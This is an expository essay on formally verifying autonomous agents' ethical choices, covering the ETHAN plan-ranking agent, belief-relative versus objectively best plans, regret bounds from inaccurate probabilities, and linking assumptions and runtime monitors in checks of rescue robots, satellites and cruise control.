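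*Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates the formal definitions. An ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles, ordered by how unethical it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. In the first version of ETHAN, the policy depends on the phase of flight, because the same movement can have different consequences in different phases. Moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but could injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground.

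Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, gives a procedure for comparing two plans that uses more than the most serious breach of each. A plan that breaches nothing beats a plan that breaches something. Otherwise, the agent sets aside the breaches that both plans share and compares the most serious ones that remain. If those are equally serious, the plan with fewer breaches wins.

The team worked out three scenarios with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot. In the first, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, runway lights stand on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the area to the right. In the second, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. In the third, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot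 find a safe place to land. Higher numbers in the table mean more serious breaches within each scenario.

| Scenario | Plan | What the plan may breach | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | Chosen |
| | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | |
| | Continue | Manned aircraft (4) | |
| Intruder | Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) | Chosen first |
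| | Return to base | Collision with aircraft (4) | Chosen when turning left fails |
| | Emergency landing | Minimum-height rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with aircraft (4) | |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | Minimum-height rule (2), critical infrastructure (4) | Chosen |
| | Land in a field with power lines | Own aircraft (1), minimum-height rule (2), objects on the ground (3), critical infrastructure (4) | |
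| | Land in a field with people | Minimum-height rule (2), people (5) | |

In the low-fuel scenario, landing on the road would put infrastructure at risk and break the minimum-height rule, and these are its only breaches. Landing on the field with power lines would involve the same breaches and two more, so the agent lands on the road.

### What the team verified

For the intruder scenario, Dennis and colleagues let each of the planner's three plans succeed or fail and verified four properties, one for each principle. Call the principles φ₁ (turn right), φ₂ (minimum height), φ₃ (objects on the ground) and φ₄ (collision with aircraft). The property for φ₃ is:

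□(B concern(φ₃) ⇒ B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

The property for φ₃ is that whenever the agent believes its selected plan may breach φ₃, it believes every other untried plan may breach φ₃ or φ₄. The property for φ₄ lists only φ₄ as a possible breach by the other plans, the one for φ₂ lists φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, and the one for φ₁ lists all four. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

The agent works out "others_violate" itself. It searches for an untried plan whose labels include nothing on the list, and if it finds none, it concludes that the others all violate something on it. This keeps the formula short, but the team had to add beliefs and rules to the program solely for the check. They call this undesirable because such additions can affect how the program runs.

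Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, summarise the result for ETHAN as showing that the agent selects a plan that breaches a principle only because all the other available options are worse. The four formulas are weaker than this. They can hold when another option is equally bad, and formulas of the same pattern can hold even when another option is better. Suppose a faulty agent in the low-fuel scenario landed in the field with power lines. The most serious principle this plan may breach is the infrastructure principle. Landing on the road may breach the same principle, and landing among people may breach a more serious one. Every formula of this pattern would therefore hold, even though the road is clearly better.

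Dennis and colleagues say that further, similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. Dennis describes a broader check for the 2016 work, which used unnamed plans with every combination of breaches. It confirmed that the agent always selected the least unethical plan. This check supports the summary much better than the four formulas do, if "worse" also covers ties.

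A separate check varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a public road only if it had no empty field. This tests the ranking as well as the program. Dennis and Fisher use a smart home to show why ethical rules need this kind of validation as well as verification. The home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people if there was a fire at night. Its designers gave burning electricity a score of −1 and people's safety a score of 10. They adopted the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. Turning on the lights counted as a bad consequence, and people needed light to find their way out, so the rules forbade the evacuation. The program had followed its rules correctly. A customer asked to approve those rules could easily have missed the problem, as the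 designers did.

### Wrong labels, wrong beliefs and missing plans

ETHAN's result depends on the planner's labels. Suppose that in the brake-failure scenario the planner leaves "people" off the label for turning right. Turning right now appears to risk only the aircraft, while turning left still appears to risk both the aircraft and the runway lights. The agent turns right, towards the member of staff, and every verified property still holds, because "others_violate" is calculated from the same labels. A plan with no labels would appear harmless, and the agent would prefer it to every labelled plan. The prototype did not test how well a planner can label its plans, since the team wrote a fixed set of plans and labels for each scenario.

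Even correct labels record only that a plan may breach a principle, not how likely the breach is or how much harm it would do. The agent therefore treats a remote chance of hitting someone the same as a near certainty, and would choose a plan sure to damage the runway lights to avoid either.

An error in the ranking can be just as serious. In the program listing that Dennis and colleagues published for the brake-failure scenario, the ranks are in the opposite order from their text, so a collision with a manned aircraft is the least serious breach. This may be a printing slip, but an agent that used those ranks would continue straight towards the other aircraft. The check would catch the mistake if the verifier wrote the lists in the formulas from the intended order, but if the verifier copied them from the program, the formulas would contain the same error and the agent would pass.

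False or missing beliefs can prevent the comparison from starting. In the same program, the agent concludes that all is well unless it believes that the brakes have failed completely. If a broken sensor never reports the failure, the agent follows its normal route and never asks for alternatives. It has not selected a plan with a breach on its label, so the formulas do not constrain it. Similarly, in the intruder scenario, the agent believes that it has avoided a collision unless it believes that an intruder is approaching head-on, so a failed detector would produce the same belief as a clear sky. An agent that is mistaken about its phase of flight would apply the wrong ranking to the labels, even if the labels were accurate.

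The best plan may also be missing from the list. Suppose the aircraft could leave the runway through a gap in the lights without hitting anything, but the planner does not find the gap. The agent turns left through the lights and still satisfies its properties, because it only compares the plans it has. Dennis and Fisher note that most systems of this kind only veto or rank what another component suggests. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory were trying to let the ethical component request more options when the existing ones were not good enough, which would help only if the planner could produce a better one. ETHAN also excludes a plan that has failed once, even if circumstances have changed and it would now work. In the intruder scenario, the agent would not turn right a second time to reach the same goal, even if the other aircraft had stopped matching its movements. "Available"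 in the result therefore means that the planner has proposed the plan, the agent believes its conditions hold, and the agent has not already tried it for that goal.

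## Finding out when the believed best plan is the best plan

ETHAN picks the best plan according to its planner's labels, which may be wrong. Any agent that ranks plans by its beliefs has this problem. A proof about its choices does not show whether its top-ranked plan is actually the best, or how much worse that plan is when it isn't. Mathematics can partly answer both questions if "best according to the agent's beliefs" and "best in fact" are each defined exactly.

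### Two definitions of the best plan

Suppose every plan has a loss in every situation that might arise, and a higher loss is worse. If the agent has probabilities, let b(s) be the probability it assigns to situation s and p(s) the true probability. The expected loss of plan a, by the agent's beliefs and in truth, is

E_b(a) = Σ b(s) × loss(a, s)

E_p(a) = Σ p(s) × loss(a, s)

where Σ means adding up over all situations. The belief-relative best plan has the lowest E_b, and the objectively best plan has the lowest E_p. Regret is the E_p of the chosen plan minus the E_p of the objectively best one.

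An agent without probabilities may know only which situations it can rule out. Under a cautious rule, the agent scores each plan by its worst-case loss, the highest loss the plan has in any situation the agent cannot rule out. The belief-relative best plan has the lowest worst-case loss, and the objectively best plan has the lowest loss in the actual situation.

Both definitions use the same losses. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) allows separate scales of value for objective and subjective obligations but treats the separation as inessential, because the difference between the two kinds of obligation comes from what the agent knows.

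*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) defines a belief-relative "ought" by expected value and illustrates it with a case based on the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has had an empty stomach for at least eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong and the anaesthetist never finds out. The table gives each outcome's loss relative to the best outcome, in which the anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic to a patient who has not eaten.

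| Plan | Loss if the stomach is empty | Loss after a recent meal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Withhold it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If q is her probability that the patient has eaten recently, giving the anaesthetic has an expected loss of 2q and withholding it has a loss of 1. By her beliefs, she should therefore give it whenever q is below one half. The chart makes a recent meal seem unlikely, so she gives the anaesthetic, but the patient has eaten and dies. On the facts, she ought to have withheld it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen conclude that in their logic "ought, given her beliefs" does not imply "ought, given the facts".

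The worst-case rule would have saved this patient, since the worst case is 1 for withholding and 2 for giving. But an anaesthetist who followed it would also refuse any patient unless she was certain their stomach was empty, which would prevent many necessary operations. A claim that an agent picks the best plan by its beliefs is therefore incomplete without the rule the agent uses to choose.

### A car that cannot rule out a cyclist

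*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) uses the worst-case rule. Its agent is a driverless car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Two norms apply to the car, where a norm is a rule that requires or forbids an action, often under some condition. The car must move right if an emergency vehicle approaches (weight 1), and it must not move right if a cyclist is on its right (weight 2). The loss of a choice is the total weight of the norms it breaks. The car correctly believes that the emergency vehicle is coming and that both norms hold, but it has no belief about whether a cyclist is there.

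| Choice | Loss with no cyclist | Loss with a cyclist | Worst case by the car's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Given its beliefs, the car should stay whether or not a cyclist is there. If there is a cyclist, staying is objectively best, because its penalty is 1 and the penalty for moving is 2. If there is no cyclist, moving right is objectively best, because it has no penalty, and by staying the car holds up the emergency vehicle for no reason. Like Jackson's doctor, the car lacks information but has no false beliefs.

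The car is cautious and the anaesthetist is not, even though their losses are the same, because they follow different rules. If the car had probabilities and used the expected-loss rule, it would move right whenever it thought there was probably no cyclist. It would drive terribly with these weights because the expected-loss rule depends on their size, as the doctor's expected scores did. The worst-case rule here uses only their order. If the weight of endangering a cyclist rose from 2 to 1,000, the worst-case choice would stay the same, but the expected-loss rule would let the car move only if the chance of a cyclist were below one in a thousand.

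Engesser and Ciabattoni prefer to assume the worst case because assuming the best case would be unrealistic, and averaging would treat the possible situations as equally likely without justification. As a result, a car whose sensors can never completely rule out a cyclist will never make way for an ambulance, even if the chance of a cyclist is one in a million.

### A theorem about when the two optima agree

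Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the belief-relative and objective optima coincide if the decision problem is decision-sound, local and truthful.

- **Decision-sound** means that the agent has at least one option and that every option is consistent with the facts and norms in the description.
- **Local** means that the condition of every norm refers only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent must also have a definite belief about whether each norm holds, and the norm must govern something that the agent either controls or has a definite belief about.
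- **Truthful** means that whatever the agent believes about matters outside its control is correct.

In a local problem, the agent's beliefs and its choice determine whether each norm is broken, so a given option has the same loss in every situation the agent considers possible. That loss is therefore the option's worst-case loss. If the problem is also truthful, the option has the same loss in the actual situation. Each option then has the same loss by both standards, so the same options are best.

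The car's original problem is not local, because one norm depends on whether a cyclist is there and the other on whether an emergency vehicle is approaching. Engesser and Ciabattoni make it local by rewriting the norms. The car must now move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and does not consider a cyclist possible. It must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. Each norm has a weight of 1. In their example, no cyclist is there and the car has no belief about one. Only the prohibition applies, so moving right incurs a penalty of 1 and staying incurs none. Staying is now the best choice by both standards, as the theorem guarantees.

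However, only the specification has changed. The road, the car's beliefs and its behaviour are the same as under the original norms, when the objectively best choice was to move right. The emergency vehicle is still stuck behind a car that had room to move, so the agreement doesn't show that the car has better information. The truthfulness condition doesn't help either, because a car with no belief about the cyclist can't have a false one.

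The same calculation for the car's other possible beliefs gives a more worrying result.

| Car's belief about a cyclist | Cyclist there? | Car's choice | Objectively best, original norms | Objectively best, rewritten norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | no | stay | move right | stay |
| No belief | yes | stay | stay | stay |
| "No cyclist" | no | move right | move right | move right |
| "No cyclist" | yes | move right | **stay** | **move right** |
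| "Cyclist" | no | stay | move right | stay |
| "Cyclist" | yes | stay | stay | stay |

Under the rewritten norms, the objectively best choice always matches the car's choice, even when the car's belief is false. In the fourth row, the car wrongly believes that the way is clear and moves into the cyclist's space. The theorem does not cover this row because the belief is false, but the two choices still match. Both norms mention the cyclist only as something the car believes or cannot rule out, so the actual cyclist does not affect the loss. False beliefs about the norms themselves could still make the two losses differ, for example if the car believed that the prohibition did not exist.

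Writing norms about beliefs has two advantages. A car can only follow a rule whose condition it can test, and Engesser and Ciabattoni say that norms meant to guide action are commonly written this way. Such norms also make the best choice easy to compute. Engesser and Ciabattoni show how to quickly translate any decision-sound, local problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver must satisfy certain constraints and minimize the total weight of the others it breaks. The translation uses only the agent's beliefs and options, though they have yet to implement it or test how well it scales. But when a developer reports that such a car makes the "objectively best" choice, this means only that the car complies with rules about its own beliefs. To learn anything about cyclists, a verifier has to judge the car by the original norms, even if the car follows the rewritten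 ones.

Better information can make the believed best plan match the objectively best plan without any change to the norms. If the car looks to its right and correctly concludes that no cyclist is there, it moves, which is also objectively best under the original norms. The first and third rows of the table show this difference.

### How much a false probability can cost

When the agent's beliefs are probabilities, its regret can be bounded even if the plan it believes is best isn't the best plan. The bound depends on how far the agent's probabilities are from the true ones. A standard measure of this is the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true probability of any event. If the agent thinks the risk of a collision is 0.001 and it is really 0.02, and nothing else is uncertain, then d is 0.019.

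Let L be the range of the losses, from the lowest to the highest. Let a be the plan with the lowest expected loss by the agent's beliefs and o the objectively best plan. The regret is E_p(a) − E_p(o), which we can split into three parts by adding and subtracting the same terms:

[E_p(a) − E_b(a)] + [E_b(a) − E_b(o)] + [E_b(o) − E_p(o)]

The middle part is at most zero, because plan a has the lowest expected loss by the agent's beliefs. Each of the other parts is the error in the agent's estimate for a single plan. To turn the agent's probabilities into the true ones, we have to move a total probability of d from some situations to others, and this can change a plan's expected loss by at most d × L. Therefore

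regret ≤ 2dL

*Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for scores between 0 and 1, and multiplying by L extends it to any range. The paper also covers an agent that chooses a plan that is, by its own beliefs, worse than the best one by e. The limit then becomes 2dL + e. Verifying the agent's choices can show that e is zero, but it does not affect d. Establishing d requires evidence about the agent's beliefs.

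Suppose a collision with a cyclist has a loss of 1,000 and failing to yield has a loss of 5. The car estimates a 0.001 probability that a cyclist will ride up on the right during the manoeuvre, but the true probability is 0.02.

| Choice | Expected loss by the car's beliefs | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
| Stay | 5 | 5 |

The car moves right, and its regret is 20 − 5 = 15. The limit is 2 × 0.019 × 1,000 = 38.

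The regret falls below the limit for two reasons. Staying costs 5 whether or not a cyclist appears, so the car can misjudge only moving right, which lowers the limit from 38 to 19. The car also believed moving right was better by 4, and subtracting this from 19 leaves the regret of 15.

No general limit on regret can be lower than 2dL. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example much like guessing the result of a biased coin. Suppose a wrong guess has a loss of 1, and an agent believes the probability of heads is 0.49 when it is really 0.59. The agent guesses tails, which has an expected loss of 0.59, whereas guessing heads has an expected loss of 0.41. Its regret is 0.18, just under the limit of 0.2. If we move the agent's belief closer to 0.5 and keep the true probability 0.1 above it, the regret gets as close to 0.2 as we like.

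In Zhang and colleagues' version, the true probabilities are those that fit the information the agent has. Zero regret therefore means that nobody could have chosen better on average from the same observations. People could still get hurt, and a better sensor might have helped.

### Why rare catastrophes weaken the limit

The limit multiplies the total error in the agent's beliefs by the range of losses, and a single catastrophe can determine that range. To guarantee that the car's regret is no more than 5, the loss from failing to yield, we would need its probabilities to be within 0.0025 of the truth. If the loss from a collision were 100,000 instead of 1,000, they would have to be within 0.000025. The more serious the worst outcome, the more accurate the beliefs have to be, and if that outcome is also rare, there are few cases from which to learn its probability.

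The limit also doesn't depend on which belief is wrong. Suppose the car is right about the risk from cyclists but is off by 0.019 in its probability that the emergency vehicle will turn off before reaching it. This error can change the expected loss of staying by at most 0.019 × 5, or about 0.1, so the regret is also at most 0.1. The limit is still 38, about 400 times larger, because L includes the loss from a collision that is unrelated to the error.

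A small d can also be falsely reassuring. An error of 0.019 is less than two percentage points, which most people would consider accurate, but the true risk of a collision is 20 times what the car believes. In a thousand such manoeuvres, the car expects one collision, but about 20 occur.

### Beliefs in combination and over many steps

An agent can have the right probability for each fact and still be badly wrong about the probability that the facts are true together. Zhang and colleagues study this error in systems that score items one at a time but make a decision about a group. In their simplest case, two items each succeed with probability 0.5, but a shared hidden cause makes them succeed or fail together. The probability that both succeed is therefore 0.5, but a system that treats them as independent calculates 0.25.

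For example, a robot might have to choose between a steep ramp, where it crashes only if both its brakes fail, and a longer route with a loss of 5. Each brake fails one time in a hundred, and the robot knows this. If it treats the failures as independent, it believes that both brakes fail together one time in ten thousand. A crash has a loss of 1,000, so the robot believes the ramp has an expected loss of 0.1 and takes it. But if frost is the only cause of failure and always affects both brakes, they fail together one time in a hundred, and the ramp's true expected loss is 10. The robot's regret is then 5, although a tester who checked its belief about each brake would have found no mistake. The distance d therefore has to cover whole situations, such as both brakes failing, and not just single facts.

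Errors also build up in plans with many steps. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) considers an agent that plans with a model of how each action changes the situation. If the model's probabilities are off by at most d at each step, its predicted probabilities for the situation after t steps can be off by as much as 1 − (1 − d)^t. An error of 0.019 per step can grow to about 0.17 after ten steps and 0.85 after a hundred.

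Lobel and Parr derive the largest possible error in the estimated value of any one plan and prove that no smaller limit holds in general. By the same three-part argument, an agent that picks the best plan according to its model loses at most twice that amount. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, the model is right about the earnings, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so the total is at most 100. With an error of 0.001 per step, the agent loses at most about 18. With an error of 0.019 per step, the limit is about 131, which is more than the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests, based on Lobel and Parr's result, that improvement has to come from how the model learns, not from a tighter analysis.

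### When a false belief is harmless

A false belief causes no regret if the plan that ranks first under it is objectively the best. This is always the case when the belief doesn't change the ranking of plans. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent must predict whether something will happen. It believes the probability is 0.6, but the true probability is 0.9. It predicts "yes", as it would have done with the true probability, so its regret is zero even though d is 0.3.

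For the car with losses of 1,000 and 5, the choice changes at a risk of 0.005, where moving right has an expected loss of 5. The car's belief is harmless if the believed risk and the true risk are on the same side of this threshold.

| Believed risk | True risk | Car's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | move right | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | stay | 0 |
| 0.0049 | 0.0051 | move right | 0.1 |
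| 0.001 | 0.02 | move right | 15 |

The second row has by far the largest error and no regret. In the third row, a tiny error changes the choice, but the regret is small because the two plans are almost equally good.

Research on decision-focused learning uses this gap between accuracy and good decisions. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) measures a prediction's regret, which is how much worse the decision based on it is than the best decision, separately from its error. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) describes a training method that filters out the parts of the error with no effect on the decision. It adds that accuracy and good decisions do not inherently conflict, and that in some settings reducing ordinary prediction error also reduces expected regret.

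A verifier rarely knows the true probabilities, so it usually can't check which side of a threshold they are on. But the derivation of the limit also gives a test that needs only an upper limit on d. If the agent's chosen plan beats every other plan by at least 2dL according to its beliefs, it is also objectively best. Suppose the car believes the risk is 0.05 and stays. By its beliefs, moving right has an expected loss of 50, and staying is better by 45. If there is good evidence that d is at most 0.02, then 2dL is at most 40, and staying must be objectively best.

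The test is much harder to pass when the car takes the risk of moving right. Moving right can look better than staying by at most 5, because 5 is the whole penalty for staying. The car's probabilities would then have to be within 0.0025 of the truth, or closer if it believes there is some risk. The limit on d is a linking assumption, and the test is only as reliable as the evidence for that assumption.

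A false belief that is harmless now may become harmful when the agent gets new options. Suppose the car believes the risk of collision is 0.001 when it is really 0.004. This error makes no difference while the car can only move or stay. An engineer then adds a third plan, in which the car slows down and checks for cyclists before moving, with a loss of 2 and no risk of collision. The car still believes that moving at once has the lowest expected loss, at 1. The true expected loss of moving at once is 4, so the new plan is objectively best, and the car now has a regret of 2 even though its belief and behaviour haven't changed.

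## Checking the agent's choices and adding assumptions about the world

A linking assumption is a stated condition that a verifier needs to get from a claim about the agent's choice to a claim about the world. A limit on the error in the agent's probabilities is one example. BDI agents usually store plain statements instead of probabilities, so their linking assumptions are usually plain conditions too, such as "the sensor is never wrong". *Practical Verification*, by Dennis and colleagues, describes a method that checks the agent's choices without assuming that its beliefs are true, and then adds such conditions as separate statements.

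### The five steps

1. Write the agent's program and list every input that can create a belief, along with every command that the agent can send.
2. Run the model checker on the program and let it supply every combination of inputs. This establishes a property of the agent's beliefs and choices.
3. State any assumptions about the world as separate formulas, and deduce what follows from them together with the checked property.
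4. If the program changes, return to the first step. If only the knowledge about the world changes, revise the assumptions and repeat the deduction.
5. If several agents work together, check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

Any claim about the world comes from the third step. The assumptions are separate formulas, so someone who doubts one can replace it without rerunning the model checker, which may save hours.

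### A robot that searches for a survivor

The team's simplest example is the robot that searches rubble for survivors. They model the area as a three-by-three grid with at most one human on it. The robot's sensor detects a human only in the robot's own square. The robot keeps picking an unchecked square and moving there until it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty, and then it can leave.

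The sensor's report is the only input. Each time the robot consults the sensor, the checker follows one run in which the robot believes it sees a human and another in which it doesn't. The team verified this property for all nine squares (x, y):

□¬B human ⇒ ◊B at(x, y)

If the robot never believes that it sees a human, then for every square, it will eventually believe that it is in that square. The check covered 13 states and took 14 seconds.

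This property does not mention where the robot or the human really is. To deduce that the robot finds the human, the team added three assumptions, which must hold at every moment:

- The robot believes that it sees a human if, and only if, a human is in its square.
- The robot believes that it is in a square if, and only if, it is in that square.
- There is a human on the grid, who stays in the same square.

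The robot has found the human when they are in the same square and the robot believes that it sees the human. To prove that this eventually happens, suppose the robot never believes that it sees a human. By the checked property, it will at some point believe that it is in the human's square. Its beliefs about its position are correct, so it is in that square, and so is the human, who has not moved. Its sensor is accurate, so it believes that it sees a human, which contradicts what we supposed. The robot must therefore believe at some point that it sees a human, and because its sensor is accurate, a human is in its square. Dennis and colleagues also confirmed the result with an automatic theorem prover.

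### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

If any of the assumptions is false, the robot may leave without the human. The sensor can fail in two ways, so there are four cases.

| What goes wrong | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Missed detection: the sensor reports nothing in the human's square | Visits all nine squares, believes that the area is empty and leaves |
| False detection: the sensor reports a human in an empty square | Believes that it has found the human and leaves before it reaches the right square |
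| Wrong position: the wheels slip on the way to the human's square | Believes that it has checked that square and later leaves |
| Moving human: the human crawls into a square that the robot has already checked | Visits the remaining squares, believes that the area is empty and leaves |

The checked property holds in all four cases. It holds after a false detection because it covers only runs in which the robot never believes it sees a human. In the last case, the sensor and wheels work perfectly and every belief about the robot's position is true, but the search still fails.

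Missed and false detections affect different parts of the proof. If the sensor never misses a human but sometimes reports one who isn't there, the other assumptions still guarantee that the robot will eventually believe it sees a human, though this belief may be false. If the sensor never gives a false report but sometimes misses people, any human it reports is real, but the robot may not find the one on the grid. An engineer can often reduce one kind of error by changing the sensor's threshold, while increasing the other, so "the sensor is reliable" is too vague to support either conclusion.

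The assumption about position is stronger than it looks. The program updates its belief about the robot's position as part of the plan for moving, before the robot moves, rather than reading the position from a sensor. Dennis and colleagues accept this in a simple example but say that it would be dangerous in practice. On a real robot, the belief would be briefly false during every move, even if the wheels never slipped. The proof would also work with the weaker assumption that the robot visits every square it believes it has visited, which is much easier to defend.

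The assumption about the sensor also covers software, since the interpreter that runs the agent's program has to turn each sensor report into a belief at the right time. The team points out that a verifier could check this part using the symbol P, which stands for percepts.

### Why false beliefs don't affect the choice claim

The check includes the sensor's reports but doesn't model whether a human is present. Like the obstacle agent, the robot responds only to its inputs, so it does the same thing whether a trapped person or a warm pipe caused the report "human". The runs that the checker explores therefore include every pattern of true and false reports. If the property holds in all of them, it holds however badly the sensor performs.

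For the same reason, the check cannot support a claim about the world. It gives the same result whether the robot rescues someone or stops beside a warm pipe. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* states that checks of this kind assume correct sensors. That assumption is needed to conclude that the robot finds the human, but not to draw conclusions about the robot's choices.

The choice claim still depends on which inputs are listed and when they can change. The rescue robot's position was not an input, so the checker never tried a run in which the robot discovered halfway through that it was in the wrong square. A program with a position sensor could behave badly at that moment, and the check would reveal this only if it included the sensor. In their satellite example, Dennis and colleagues let inputs change only when the agent takes an action, assuming for simplicity that its reasoning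 takes no time. "Every combination" therefore means every combination of the listed inputs at the moments when the checker allows them to change.

### A satellite with broken thrusters

The satellite agent is a harder test because its programmers did not originally write it with verification in mind. The agent has to move a satellite in low Earth orbit to a given position in a formation. The satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines, and the agent can switch lines if one ruptures. When fuel pressure drops, for instance, the agent's perception software adds the belief that a thruster is broken. The team found the agent's possible inputs by reading this software and listing every belief it could add.

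They then assumed that if the agent requests a plan for reaching its position, it eventually believes that it has a plan, and that if it carries out the plan, it eventually believes that it has arrived. AJPF can handle such assumptions directly, because they concern only the agent's actions and beliefs. The table shows three of the results for a satellite that has to take the middle position in a line.

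| Result, given the two assumptions | Thruster failures among the inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent eventually believes that it is holding its position | none | 33 | 12 s |
| It eventually believes this, or it believes that a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It eventually believes that it is holding its position, if switching fuel lines also works and a broken thruster never makes it give up | x only | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |

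None of these results proves that the satellite is in the middle of the line. To prove that, the team would need evidence for another assumption, that whenever the agent believes it is holding the middle position, it really is there. The assumption that a plan always succeeds is also doubtful, and Dennis and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to guarantee it.

The check found faults that simulation and testing had missed. The original program did not properly handle news of a broken thruster that arrived after the agent had abandoned its manoeuvre, or a thruster that broke again after a successful repair. The team added plans for these cases.

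### The cost of trying everything

The number of states grows quickly with the number of inputs. Adding thruster failures multiplied the number of states by about 500, and the team limited the last satellite check to one thruster because including all three made the check too large. The agent's own reasoning also adds to the checking time. For another property of the rescue robot, enlarging the grid from nine squares to 36 raised the number of states only from 52 to 187, but the time rose from 31 seconds to more than 14 minutes. Dennis and colleagues blame this slowdown on an inefficient implementation of the programming language.

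Checking agents separately, as in the fifth step, reduces the work. The team added a robot that lifts rubble when the searching robot sends it a message. They checked that the searcher sends a message if it believes it has found a human, and that the lifter, if it receives the message, eventually believes the human is free. These checks took 80 states and 25 seconds in total, whereas checking both robots together took 254 states and 78 seconds. Either way, the result depends on assuming that messages arrive.

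This result depended on a lifter that concluded the human was free once it had moved some rubble. In a second version, the lifter keeps working until its sensors report that the area is clear. The team could no longer verify that it ever believes the human is free, because the sensors may never report this. They could verify that it eventually intends to free the human, unless it already believes the human is free. Without a further assumption, less can be proved about the second lifter, even though it has better grounds for its belief. A result can therefore look stronger only because the agent forms beliefs too easily.

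Checking every possible input pattern can also turn up failures on patterns that never occur. For example, the checks of a cruise-control agent include cases in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, so a program that misbehaved only in those cases would fail even if no driver ever pressed both pedals. Dennis and colleagues say it is debatable whether such cases are unrealistic, since a broken sensor could send contradictory reports.

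### Leaving out inputs

A verifier can make the check smaller and faster by leaving out input patterns that seem impossible, but the result then depends on that judgement. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) tested this on a cruise-control agent in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*. They verified that, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always either believe this again eventually or believe that it is braking. With all inputs allowed, this took 949 states and about 19 minutes. When they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals, it took 355 states and less than five minutes.

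The team also showed how adding assumptions can go wrong. Their original agent braked in unsafe conditions even if the driver was trying to accelerate. Many people think that a car should not override its driver, so the team wrote a version that did not. This version failed the check that allowed all inputs, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. It passed once the team assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. The team then made the car crash in a motorway simulator by accelerating in unsafe conditions.

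Assumptions can be wrong in less obvious ways. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), a later version of this work, assumes that the car never believes it is at the speed limit until it has believed that the driver is accelerating. The stated reason is that a car must accelerate to reach the limit. But the agent can also accelerate the car, so the assumption excludes a situation that cruise control is meant to produce, in which the car reaches the limit without the driver touching the pedal.

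Some checks need assumptions to finish. The 2021 work also covers a simulated Mars rover that patrols four waypoints. AJPF ran out of memory when every input pattern was allowed. The team then added constraints. For example, they assumed that the rover never believes its mast is both open and closed, and that a command to open the mast always leads to the belief that it is open. With these constraints, the check finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states.

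Instead of guessing an assumption, one can calculate it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method for systems that use a neural network for perception. The method first checks that the rest of the system is safe if the network is always right. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, meaning the one that excludes no more outputs than necessary. The calculation does not guarantee that the network will meet this assumption, so the method also provides for checking the outputs during operation.

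### Monitoring assumptions during operation

A monitor is a program that observes a running system and compares events with a formal description of what should happen. Ferrando and colleagues write their assumptions in one such description and use it to generate both the monitor and the model checker's inputs. This reduces the risk that the monitor checks for something other than the assumptions used in the proof. In the motorway simulation, the monitor raised an alarm at the moment the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions.

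Luckcuck and colleagues point out that model checking does not affect the agent's performance, because it happens before the agent goes into service. A monitor, however, uses memory and processor time while the agent is working. In the 2021 experiments, monitoring added only about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover, and memory use barely changed.

These monitors observe which beliefs the agent's perception software adds or removes and which actions the agent takes, so they can detect a forbidden combination, such as "the driver is accelerating" without "it is safe". But they cannot check whether the beliefs are true. If a faulty distance sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate when another car is just ahead, the driver can accelerate into that car without triggering an alarm. If the rescue robot's sensor misses the human, the monitor observes the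 same thing as it would if the square were empty. To detect the error, it would need another source of information, such as a second sensor that does not fail in the same circumstances.

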